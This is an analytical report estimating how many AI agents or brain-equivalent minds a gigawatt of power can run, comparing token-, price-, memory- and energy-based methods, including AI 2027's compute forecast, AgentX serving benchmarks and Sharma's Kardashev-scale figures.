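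Even so, multiplying an hour's tokens by eight is questionable. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that one eight-hour task may need more planning, checking and backtracking than eight one-hour tasks. METR's time horizons also typically use a 50% success rate. If half the attempts fail, counting their tokens doubles the tokens per finished task and halves the number of workers.

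Another problem is which tokens to count. An agent on a long task rereads its instructions, files and earlier steps many times, and writes comparatively little. caseymilkweed's *Compute as People* quotes figures from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, where the average eight-hour run read 29 million tokens and wrote 499,000. A workday therefore takes about half a million tokens or nearly 30 million, depending on whether reading counts.

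Reading takes less compute than the totals suggest, because the chips can store the results of processing a text and reuse them. Without that reuse, 10²⁵ FLOP a day would cover only 0.6 to 3.4 million eight-hour runs at GPT-5's FLOP per token (own arithmetic). Such a run may not produce what a human expert would in the same time.

Later figures from real use count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. The Effective Altruism Forum post first assumed 140 million tokens per workday. Then Mo Putera, a reader, pointed out SemiAnalysis's records of financial analysts using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which suggest 7 to 30 million. The author cut the central estimate to around 10 million. One set of records changed the estimate more than tenfold, which suggests how little anyone has measured.

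Companies' total use gives similar amounts. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 24 million each per day. Epoch AI estimates that the models wrote about a million of those 24 million. Some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough for about 5 million written tokens from Opus 4.7. These figures show how much AI an employee uses, which may be more or less than it would take to do the employee's job.

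The number of people whose output one AI worker can match also depends on the kind of work. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that the world's chips could run 6.8 million digital employees, which might produce as much code and documents as 68 to 680 million people. The same agents are no faster than people at operating ordinary desktop software, and are sometimes slower, partly because they need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. A single figure for workers per gigawatt averages over these differences.

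### How much text the agents read

Giving an agent more to read also reduces how many tokens the hardware can write. The model has to process the whole input before it writes anything, then fetch the stored results from memory for each new token. Epoch AI acknowledged in 2025 that long inputs would lower utilization, but didn't model the effect.

In a 2026 article, Epoch AI supposes that all 3.4 million Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 run Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as GPT-5. The researchers calculate how long the chips would spend on arithmetic and on moving data, then adjust the result to match 111 real test runs. Each request produces 1,000 tokens of output.

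The table converts their results to workers at 2.7 million tokens per workday, the rate implied by the 2025 estimate. It assumes the chips draw half of the data centers' power, for a total of 8.8 gigawatts (own arithmetic).

| Tokens read per request | Tokens written per second | Minds per gigawatt | Watts per mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 73 million | 14 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 22 million | 46 |
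| 128,000 | 500 million | 1.8 million | 550 |

The middle row is the most useful because coding agents read about 25,000 tokens per request on average. Its figure is about twice the 2025 estimate of 10 to 13 million. Newer chips and a model that may well be smaller than GPT-5 could plausibly explain the increase. But coding sessions can easily reach several hundred thousand tokens, and there would be at most a tenth as many workers if each needed that much context.

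### Working back from prices

AI companies publish prices more readily than technical details, so some authors start from what the models cost to use. caseymilkweed treats about $80 of METR's spending on AI models as equal to 13 hours of human work, or about $6 an hour. That is half of what Amazon's cloud service charged for an hour on an H100, so caseymilkweed concludes that an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already solve.

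At 1,400 watts, eight hours of such work takes 5.6 kilowatt-hours. A gigawatt supplies 24 million kilowatt-hours a day, enough for 4.3 million workers at 230 watts each (own arithmetic). This estimate is fairly close to Epoch AI's figure, but it depends on a high cloud price. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) puts the full cost of owning an H100-equivalent in 2024 at $40,000, or about $1.14 an hour over a four-year life. At that price, $6 buys more than five hours on an H100, and the count falls to about 400,000 workers per gigawatt.

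The Effective Altruism Forum post uses a longer chain of prices. Its central values give the following energy for one workday (own arithmetic):

- 12 million tokens at $1.40 per million cost about $17
- 60% of that, or $10, pays for running the model
- 12% of the $10, or $1.20, pays for electricity
- At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, $1.20 buys 20 kilowatt-hours

A gigawatt would then run 1.2 million workers at about 840 watts each, roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's number. Every step in this estimate is a guess, and the token price alone ranges from 5 cents to $9 per million tokens. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* also warns that the estimate of electricity's share of the cost is based on sparse evidence. Hardware-based counts are more trustworthy because a chip's power draw doesn't change when a company cuts its prices.

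### Copies multiplied by thinking speed

Before Epoch AI's estimate, forecasters usually counted how many copies of a model a company could run and multiplied by how much faster than a person each copy thinks. Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is one example. He expected that by about 2027 the chips used to train a model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. His evidence was that models could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds.

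He gave no power figure. If the chips drew a gigawatt, each of the million copies would use 1,000 watts. Together, the copies would equal 10 to 100 million people thinking at normal speed (both figures are this report's arithmetic).

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 could run on the chips used to train it. He divided the model's training computation, about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by 115 days to get 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Once training ends, the same chips can run the model. At a trillion FLOP per token, they produce 3 million tokens a second. Davidson took human speed to be 10 tokens a second, so the chips could run 300,000 copies at that speed.

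The 2024 LessWrong essay on counting AGIs extends this to future models and tries several human speeds. The lowest is typing speed, at 1.16 tokens a second. Epoch AI's thinking speed of 380 words a minute comes to 8.4 tokens a second. The highest is 13.3, Davidson's allowance for everything a person writes, says and thinks. On the same hardware, the choice of speed changes the count by a factor of 11.

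Most of the essay's methods start from training computation and can't be converted to power without further assumptions, but one starts from chips. The essay estimates that an H100 running GPT-4 produces 256 tokens a second, and that a model in 2030 will be about 100 times larger and so 100 times slower on the same chip. With 102 million H100-equivalents, a leading company could then run 20 to 225 million AGIs. At 1,400 watts per chip, that is 140,000 to 1.6 million AGIs per gigawatt. Chips in 2030 should need less power, which would raise the count.

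The essay includes a term for how capable a model is per token. A value of 0.1 means a model needs ten tokens where a person needs one. The printed formula misplaces this term, so lower capability would give a larger number of AGIs, but the table applies it correctly. Values from 0.1 down to 0.00001 reduce the AGI population by a factor of 10 to 100,000. METR's tasks give values of 0.03 to 0.3 for GPT-5, so the essay's more extreme values look too pessimistic for software work.

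Its final average is less useful because it combines estimates for different years that rest on contradictory assumptions, so it doesn't describe any particular situation. The average of all the estimates is 2.8 billion AGIs, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a leading company develops superhuman AI within a few years. In a supplementary compute forecast, Romeo Dean expects the company to run about a million copies of a superintelligent model at the end of 2027, each at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second. The copies would use 6% of the company's computing power, and most of the rest would go to experiments, training and generating data.

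Dean puts the company's total power at 10 gigawatts, so 6% is 0.6 gigawatts. But the forecast's more detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, which is about 320 words a second, or 32 times human speed. The difference matters when the number of copies is multiplied by their speed (own arithmetic).

| | Summary | Detailed table |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 million | 600,000 |
| Speed, compared with a person | 50 times | 32 times |
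| Equivalent people thinking nonstop | 50 million | 19 million |
| Copies per gigawatt | 1.7 million | 1 million |
| Watts per copy | 600 | 1,000 |
| Minds per gigawatt, at human speed | 83 million | 32 million |
| Watts per mind, at human speed | 12 | 31 |

A company can't freely exchange copies for speed, as multiplying the two would suggest, because running each copy faster reduces total output. In Dean's calculation, a thousand of the chips he imagines could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, for a total of 20 million tokens a second. To reach 1,350 tokens a second, each copy has to spread over ten chips and share them with only nine others. The same thousand chips then run 1,000 copies and produce a total of 1.35 million tokens a second. Each copy is 30 times faster, but total output falls by a factor of 15.

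Dean's table also implies about 37 trillion tokens a day per gigawatt, almost the same as the 35 trillion from Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2025. Dean's forecast still gives far more minds because Dean counts an AI token as roughly equal to a token of human thought. At Epoch AI's 2.7 million tokens per workday, Dean's 0.6 gigawatts would run about 8 million workers (own arithmetic). Dean could reasonably reject that rate because it describes GPT-5, and a superintelligent model should get much more done with each token.

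### The forecast beside 2026 figures

The supply of chips has grown faster than Dean expected. He projected that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25 times a year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that it has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. From March 2025 to December 2027, Dean's rate would multiply the total by 9, and Emberson's would multiply it by 27 (own arithmetic).

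Dean's 10 gigawatts for the leading company also looks reasonable or low. The AI Corner's *AI labs control world compute* reports a projection by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that the two frontier labs will grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 6 at the end of the year and 18 a year later. If those totals cover both labs, each would have about 9 gigawatts at the end of 2027. But OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so Patel may mean 18 gigawatts each.

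Dean's forecast assumed 750 watts per H100-equivalent for 2025, but OpenAI's fleet used about 1,100. If his 550 watts for 2027 is too low by the same proportion, a gigawatt would run about a third fewer minds.

The copies in the forecast run on a chip that AI companies would design for themselves in 2027, with AI's help. Its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can fetch data, would be 720 trillion bytes a second. The chip is the most speculative part of the hardware forecast, but it has little effect on the power estimate. Dean projected 19.2 trillion bytes a second for the R200 Ultra, a chip in Nvidia's Rubin series. At that speed, matching his 10,000 imagined chips would take 375,000 Rubin chips, which draw about 0.94 gigawatts at 2,500 watts each. If the links between chips didn't slow the work further, the count from his detailed table would drop from 32 million minds per gigawatt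 to about 21 million (own arithmetic).

Companies are also using more AI in their own research. Dean expected the share of computing power used to run research assistants to rise from 3% in 2025 to 4% in 2026. Combined with the growth of the company's chips, that would increase the computing power for research assistants about fivefold (own arithmetic). Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds that use by OpenAI's researchers has recently grown much faster, measured by what it would cost at public prices. At that rate, use grows fivefold in less than three months.

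The forecast's dates for capabilities are harder to judge. It predicts AI that outperforms the best human programmers in early 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since clarified that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed six models as tested on the group's own office tasks, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

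Counts in H100-equivalents are becoming less reliable because they measure arithmetic, and agents depend heavily on memory. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares this 4.6-fold growth in capacity for running agents with 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit computing power. An average H100-equivalent could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier (own arithmetic). Dean had already switched from FLOP/s to memory bandwidth for counting copies, and Li and Bye start from the amount of memory that manufacturers can ship.

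## Counting AI agents by the memory needed to run them

A chip running a language model often runs out of memory before it runs out of computing capacity. Its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) must hold both the model's weights and the KV cache. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and the chip has to read them again for every token it generates. The KV cache stores intermediate results ("keys" and "values") from all the text in a session so far. Without it, the model would have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. All the sessions on a group of chips can share one copy of the weights, but each session needs its own cache, which grows as the agent works.

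### How many sessions fit on one chip

This example runs the open model Kimi K2.6 on Nvidia's GB300 rack, using Epoch AI's figures for the model. Its trillion weights take up half a byte each, or 500 gigabytes in total. A session with 8,000 tokens of text needs a cache of 0.28 gigabytes. The rack links 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, each with about 288 gigabytes of memory.

The weights are too big for one chip, so the rack spreads them over all 72. Each chip then holds about 7 gigabytes of weights and has 281 left for caches, enough for about 1,000 sessions of 8,000 tokens.

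The chip also has to read the weights and caches fast enough. Its memory can deliver 8,000 gigabytes a second, but Epoch AI's comparison with real test runs suggests that it achieves about 30% of that, or 2,400. Epoch AI assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens a second. At that speed, the chip can read about 69 gigabytes between tokens. The weights take up 7 gigabytes, leaving 62 for the caches of 220 sessions. The table repeats the calculation for longer sessions (own arithmetic).

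| Tokens in the session | Cache, gigabytes | Sessions that fit in one chip's memory | Sessions one chip can serve at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.28 | 1,000 | 220 |
| 25,000 | 0.88 | 320 | 70 |
| 128,000 | 4.5 | 63 | 14 |
| 1 million | 35 | 8 | fewer than 2 |

The last column applies when all sessions are writing at once. An agent waiting for a program to finish still takes up memory, but the chip doesn't have to read its cache, so a realistic number lies between the two columns. Operators can also get more tokens from each read with speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this makes writing about three times as fast.

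When a model first reads a long document, however, arithmetic is the limit, because the chip can process thousands of tokens for each read of the weights. But agents mostly reread. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion. Most of what the agents read was text they had already seen.

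Model designers now save memory by having models do more arithmetic. Kimi K2.6, for example, compresses its cache, which roughly quadruples the arithmetic needed to look back over earlier text.

### From memory shipments to agents

Epoch AI's report *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* (October 2026) starts from the supply of HBM because it limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. As Li and Bye summarize the method, the report projects HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027, works out how many GB300-equivalent chips that memory could supply, and multiplies that number by how many agents each chip could run at once.

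Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the result at 33 to 171 million agents for frontier models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model that is much cheaper to run, the same chips could support about 1.9 billion. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the range across five models, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 the lowest at 30 to 60 million agents.

Li and Bye equate the frontier agents with 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The conversion is correct, since an agent can run all 168 hours of the week while an employee works 40, and multiplying the number of agents by 168 ÷ 40 gives 139 to 718 million. Stewart rounds the upper figure to 720 million. Even the low end exceeds the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

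These totals assume that every chip runs agents around the clock. If only 44% of that capacity ran agents, matching the share that OpenAI devoted to running finished models in 2025, the chips would run 15 to 75 million frontier agents, which would work as many hours as 61 to 316 million employees (own arithmetic).

### Replaying real coding sessions

The number of agents a chip can run has to be measured, and older tests are a poor guide. They typically sent a model 8,000 tokens, asked for 1,000 back and then started over. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark that imitates agents more closely, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in August 2026.

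AgentX replays 393 sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded from its own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The firm removed the content but kept the timing of the requests and the pattern of repeated text. AgentX increases the number of sessions running at once and measures how fast each one gets its answers. In the tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, half of all requests contained more than 88,000 tokens and one in ten more than 272,000, while the median reply was 413 tokens. Sessions also launch helper agents with fresh contexts, which causes sudden bursts of new text to process.

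SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* shows how memory limits the number of concurrent sessions. A server with eight B300 chips had room for about 43 million tokens of cached text, and 384 sessions slightly overfilled it. A server with eight older B200 chips had room for 22 million tokens, and with 196 sessions it had to fetch almost 20% of the repeated text from its slower ordinary memory.

The B300 server has 50% more memory than the B200 server but holds twice as much cached text, because the model's weights take up the same space on both. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up about 800 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The B200 server has 1,536 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 736 for caches. The B300 server has 2,304, which leaves 1,504 (own arithmetic).

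AgentX does not measure the quality of the agents' work. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* distinguishes serving tests, which measure how many sessions a system can handle and how long they wait, from tests of whether an agent completes its task correctly.

### Agents per gigawatt

The AgentX result works out to 48 sessions per chip. A Blackwell Ultra chip draws 1,400 watts, or 2,800 watts including its share of the data center's other power use, if chips account for half of the total. A gigawatt could therefore power about 357,000 chips, which could run about 17 million DeepSeek agents at 58 watts each.

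AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives a higher figure. It adds agents until the system can no longer meet both a minimum speed and a maximum wait for the first token. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the speed targets are 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second. The 61 million agents per gigawatt that Wccftech reported comes from this benchmark. If the benchmark's power measurement leaves out cooling and power conversion, applying a facility overhead factor of 1.25 lowers the count to 49 million.

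The two benchmarks can also be used to estimate roughly how much hardware Epoch AI's 1.9 billion agents would need. At 48 agents per chip, they would need about 40 million GB300-equivalents, which would draw about 110 gigawatts. At AgentPerf's rate of about 137 per chip, they would need 14 million chips and 39 gigawatts.

Both chip counts look reachable by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped so far have a combined memory bandwidth of 68 to 75 million terabytes a second, equal to that of about 9 million GB300s, and that the total is growing at least fourfold a year. Finding enough power to run the chips may be harder, and Li and Bye warn that data center construction could delay their use.

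The table gives Epoch AI's estimates in common units. The conversion assumes that the chips run DeepSeek V4 Pro at each benchmark's rate and scales the frontier rows down in proportion to the number of agents (own arithmetic).

| Agents on the same chips | Minds per gigawatt, AgentX rate | Watts per mind | Minds per gigawatt, AgentPerf rate | Watts per mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 billion, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17 million | 58 | 49 million | 20 |
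| 171 million, frontier (high) | 1.5 million | 650 | 4.4 million | 230 |
| 33 million, frontier (low) | 300,000 | 3,400 | 850,000 | 1,200 |

Frontier agents running nonstop on a gigawatt would work as many hours as 1.3 to 18 million full-time employees. That range includes the 2025 token method's estimate of 10 million digital workers per gigawatt. The agreement is mildly reassuring because the two methods share few inputs, but it could be a coincidence, since the token method measures work done and this one measures hours.

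### Why frontier models run so few agents

Epoch AI estimates that the same chips can run 32 to 63 times as many agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro as with Claude Fable 5. The difference in model size accounts for little of this gap. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but Quilici and colleagues estimate that Fable 5 is in the same size range as Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, which is less than twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has.

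Stored at 4 bits each, those weights take up 1,400 gigabytes. On an eight-chip B300 server, they leave 40% less room for caches than DeepSeek's weights do. On a full GB300 rack, which has 20,700 gigabytes of memory, they leave only 3% less (own arithmetic).

The rest of the gap must have other causes. A frontier model may use more weights for each token than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which uses only 49 billion. It may also need a larger cache for the same amount of text, or its owner may serve it faster, with fewer sessions per chip.

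The method may also contribute. Outsiders can time DeepSeek on their own chips but not Claude. The frontier figures probably depend on the cost of an agent-hour, which Epoch AI lists among its inputs alongside memory supply and serving benchmarks. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the hardware served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the low revenue figure goes with the low agent count and the high with the high, a frontier agent costs about $18 to $45 an hour (own arithmetic). Those prices include the seller's profit. If Epoch AI didn't subtract it, the estimate overstates what a frontier agent needs to run, and the true number of agents per gigawatt is higher.

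### What FLOP/s leaves out

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which rates chips by how well they run finished models. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips on memory, communication between chips, and FLOP/s. The index uses the GB300 as its unit, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026).

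By this index, capacity for running agents grows 4.6-fold a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power. At these rates, agent capacity would grow 21-fold in two years and computing power 6.8-fold, so a forecast that assumed a fixed number of FLOP/s per agent would be too low by a factor of three (own arithmetic). Epoch AI estimates that memory bandwidth grows 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, which is close to the growth in agent capacity, as expected if memory is the main limit on agents.

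Epoch AI's earlier forecast, made in May 2026, was lower, with capacity growing 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and length of text. Epoch AI reasoned that computing power was growing more slowly than bandwidth and would eventually limit capacity. That could still prove right in the long run, since computing speed would again be the limit on a chip with plenty of memory.

Counting by FLOP/s can also badly overstate how many agents a chip can run today. A Blackwell Ultra chip performs up to 1.5 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit FLOP/s, and DeepSeek V4 Pro needs about 98 billion FLOP to write a token. At 30% utilization and 20 tokens a second for each agent, the chip should run about 2,300 agents, but AgentX filled the chip's memory with 48 (own arithmetic). Part of the difference arises because this count, like most based on FLOP per token, omits the arithmetic for reading new text and looking back over long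 contexts. Such counts therefore need a utilization figure measured on agents.

Comparisons between chips go wrong in the same way. The GB300 has 1.5 times the GB200's 4-bit speed and memory, yet SemiAnalysis found it produced up to 2.83 times as many tokens with DeepSeek V4 Pro. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, a chip from the previous generation. Quilici and colleagues attribute the H200's poor results under heavy loads to its lack of memory.

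The number of agents that fit in a chip's memory means little without their speed because, as with Dean's copies, running each agent faster lowers the total output. Nexithon Technologies quotes results for Nvidia's Rubin system from the industry group MLCommons. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced about 48,900 tokens a second in total, or 32 for each user. With five requests, it produced only about 800 tokens a second in total, but 161 for each user.

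Memory per agent also depends on the model's design. Qwen3.5, another open Chinese model, replaces the growing cache in many of its layers with a store of fixed size, so long sessions take much less memory. Software is improving too. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 changes to the main serving programs that developers tested against AgentX. The figure of 48 agents per chip therefore applies to one model on 2026 software, and many more agents could fit in the same memory with a later model.

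### Agents now running

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal platforms in August 2026. At the table's rates for frontier models, they would draw 7 to 100 megawatts. These agents amount to less than 0.1% of even the low estimate of 33 million (own arithmetic). That comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets one company's internal use in 2026 against the world's hardware at the end of 2027, and because Anthropic's figure leaves out its customers' agents.

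Li and Bye leave open whether demand will grow fast enough to justify the investment or there will be a glut of agents. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. At $18 to $45 an hour, that would pay for only 2.5 to 6.5 million frontier agents running nonstop (own arithmetic).

By contrast, Epoch AI's article from May found that the number of tokens AI companies process was growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the supply, and predicted a shortage. Token growth probably overstates the growth in demand for computing, because so many of the agents' tokens are reread text, which takes little computing to process.

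Falling prices also make the revenue comparison uncertain. Stewart reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. If customers are content with today's level, a trillion dollars could buy 13 times as many agents a year later, or 33 to 84 million. The number will grow much more slowly if they keep switching to the newest and most expensive models.

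## What today's grid and world energy use could support

Multiplying minds per gigawatt by the gigawatts available gives a number of minds to compare with the human population. Energy agencies usually publish annual totals in terawatt-hours, which must first be converted to continuous power in gigawatts. A year has 8,760 hours, so 1,000 terawatt-hours a year equals about 114 gigawatts.

In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. It projects that they will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the IEA's projection had risen to about 1,000 terawatt-hours by November 2026.

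AI data centers had about 29.6 gigawatts of power in late 2025, of which the chips accounted for 11.8, according to a Stanford report that Business Today (2026) describes. That explains why The Decoder could put the world's AI chips at only a little over 10 gigawatts. The chips' share was therefore 40%, while the calculations for Blackwell and Rubin assumed half. Using 40% would lower those counts by a fifth. The 29.6 gigawatts is probably capacity, meaning what the sites draw with everything running, while the IEA's 55 is an average over the year. AI's share of data center electricity is therefore likely to be below the 53% that the two numbers imply.

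The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. The United States uses roughly 4,200 terawatt-hours a year. Primary energy is a broader measure that includes fuel for cars, furnaces and boilers. Sharma puts it at 620 exajoules (620 billion billion joules) in 2024, an average of about 20,000 gigawatts.

The table shows how many minds each energy supply could run at a trillion FLOP per joule if all the power went to running them. The last column compares the count at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per mind with today's population of 8.1 billion people (own arithmetic).

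| Power supply | Gigawatts | Minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Minds at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | Minds per 100 people, at 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centers, late 2025 | 30 | 30 million | 3 million | 0.4 |
| All data centers, 2025 | 55 | 55 million | 5.5 million | 0.7 |
| All data centers, 2030 | 114 | 114 million | 11 million | 1.4 |
| US electricity | 480 | 480 million | 48 million | 6 |
| World electricity, 2025 | 3,260 | 3.3 billion | 330 million | 40 |
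| World primary energy, 2024 | 20,000 | 20 billion | 2 billion | 250 |

Running one artificial mind for each person alive would take 8,100 gigawatts if each mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is two and a half times the world's electricity use. If each needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, it would take four times all the energy people use in any form. The world's 8.1 billion human brains run on about 160 gigawatts, 40% more than data centers are projected to use in 2030.

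The first row assumes all chips are new, but much of the installed hardware is older. The 15 million H100-equivalents reported by The Decoder have a combined 8-bit peak of about 3 × 10²² FLOP/s. At 30% utilization, they could run 9 million minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, rather than 30 million. The 2030 row is too low because it holds efficiency at its 2026 level. If efficiency grows 29% to 40% a year, the 2030 figure rises to between 320 and 440 million minds.

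World electricity demand will grow much more slowly than chips or data centers. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA expects demand to reach 33,600 terawatt-hours in 2030, 17% more than in 2025.

### Sharma's scale, from the Earth to a galaxy

The 2 billion in the table's bottom row is the main result of Sharma's paper. Sharma uses a ranking that the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, when he was considering which civilizations might use enough energy to be detectable across interstellar distances. A Type I civilization can use the starlight that reaches its planet, a Type II civilization the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilization the output of a galaxy.

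Sharma keeps the ranking and calculates how many brain-equivalents each type's power could run. Humanity today uses 2 × 10¹³ watts, which at 10¹² FLOP per joule would support 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain, that is 2 billion brain-equivalents, or one for every four people. The other rows repeat this calculation with different power figures.

| Energy supply | Watts | Brain-equivalents, using all of it | Brain-equivalents, using 1% |
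|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity today | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 billion | 20 million |
| Type I, planet | 10¹⁶ | 1 trillion | 10 billion |
| Type II, star | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²² | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Type III, galaxy | 4 × 10³⁷ | 4 × 10³³ | 4 × 10³¹ |

Every row assumes the same 100,000 minds per gigawatt. The lower rows are unreliable as estimates, since a civilization able to enclose its star would presumably have better chips than those sold in 2026. Sharma calls everything beyond Type I a thought experiment.

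Even Type I is further off than Sharma suggests. Sharma describes humanity's score of 0.73 on Carl Sagan's logarithmic index as roughly three-quarters of the way to Type I, but in watts humanity is only 0.2% of the way there. The Earth also intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, 17 times the paper's figure for Type I, so a planet that used all of its starlight could run 17 trillion brain-equivalents (own arithmetic).

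### Testing the 2 billion

Sharma's efficiency is per joule of electricity, but most of the 2 × 10¹³ watts humanity uses today is the heat content of coal, oil and gas, and power plants lose much of that heat. If 40% of the energy became electricity, the count would fall to about 800 million.

Using 20,000 gigawatts would also take about 8 billion Blackwell chips, at 2,400 watts for each chip and its share of the data center. By one estimate from 2025, chipmakers produce the equivalent of about 5 million Blackwell chips a year, so building that many would take more than 1,600 years at that rate (own arithmetic). Sharma concludes that physical capacity "is not what binds" and that how much machine thinking humanity gets depends on how it allocates energy. That holds only for energy, because the chips that exist today could use only a tiny fraction of the world's power.

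For actual data centers in 2024, the paper starts from 47 gigawatts and assumes that AI used 5% to 30% of it. With cooling counted twice, this gives 1.8 to 11 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 180,000 to 1.1 million brain-equivalents at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain. Sharma widens the range to between 10⁵ and 10⁷ because the estimate per brain is very uncertain.

The paper later says it is a "robust" conclusion that the Earth already supplies tens of millions of brain-equivalents, but that number is above the top of its own range. Even without the mistaken overhead, and with AI at 30% and a brain at only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the count reaches only 14 million. The error probably comes from the row for 1% of world energy, which gives 20 million. But data centers used only about 0.24% of world energy in 2024, and AI used a fraction of that.

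The projection for 2030 has a similar fault. Sharma expects 10⁷ to 10⁸ brain-equivalents, but if AI uses 20% to 60% of the 108 gigawatts, the total is 2 to 6 million at the paper's central estimate for the brain (this report's calculation, leaving out the overhead). The total falls within Sharma's range only at the paper's lowest estimate for the brain.

### Three scenarios for 2035

Sharma also asks what share of present energy use would give each of 10 billion people one brain-equivalent in 2035. The answer depends on how efficient chips become, which Sharma ties to how fast training computation for leading AI models grows.

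| Scenario | Yearly growth in training computation | FLOP per joule in 2035 | Minds per gigawatt | Watts per mind | Share of world energy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 3.5 times | 10¹³ | 1 million | 1,000 | 50% |
| Better | 4.2 times | 10¹⁴ | 10 million | 100 | 5% |
| Optimistic | 10 times | 10¹⁵ | 100 million | 10 | 0.5% |

A later part of the paper gives the same three scenarios efficiencies of 10¹⁴, 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹. At these efficiencies, the Current scenario would need 5% of the world's energy instead of 50%. Sharma regards the third scenario's efficiency as close to a thermodynamic ceiling and treats that scenario as a stress test.

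Recent trends favor the table's first row. If chip efficiency grew by 29% to 40% a year, it would increase 10- to 21-fold between 2026 and 2035, reaching (1–2) × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Running one brain-equivalent per person would then take a quarter to a half of present energy use.

But at that efficiency, training can't keep growing as the scenario assumes. Training computation would rise 80,000-fold in nine years and efficiency only tenfold, so a training run's energy use would rise 8,000-fold. Sharma estimates that a leading run in 2026 uses 83 gigawatt-hours, so a single run in 2035 would need about 660 terawatt-hours, more than all the world's data centers used in 2025 (own arithmetic).

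### Shiller's supply of digital minds

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), Derek Shiller, a philosopher at the research group Rethink Priorities, addresses the different question of how many AI systems will exist that people might reasonably have moral concerns about. He scores systems on five traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in an environment, the capacity to learn and change, and general intelligence. A system needs several of these traits, but not all five, to count as a digital mind. It doesn't have to match a person's abilities, and Shiller takes no position on whether such systems are conscious.

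He estimates supply by multiplying the world's AI computing power by the share that goes to digital minds, then dividing by the FLOP/s each one needs. He bases computing power on sales figures, which give an estimate of 5 million Blackwell chips a year. Production at that rate adds 1.3 × 10²² FLOP/s of peak speed each year. Chips last five to eight years, so the total keeps growing for a while even if production stays flat.

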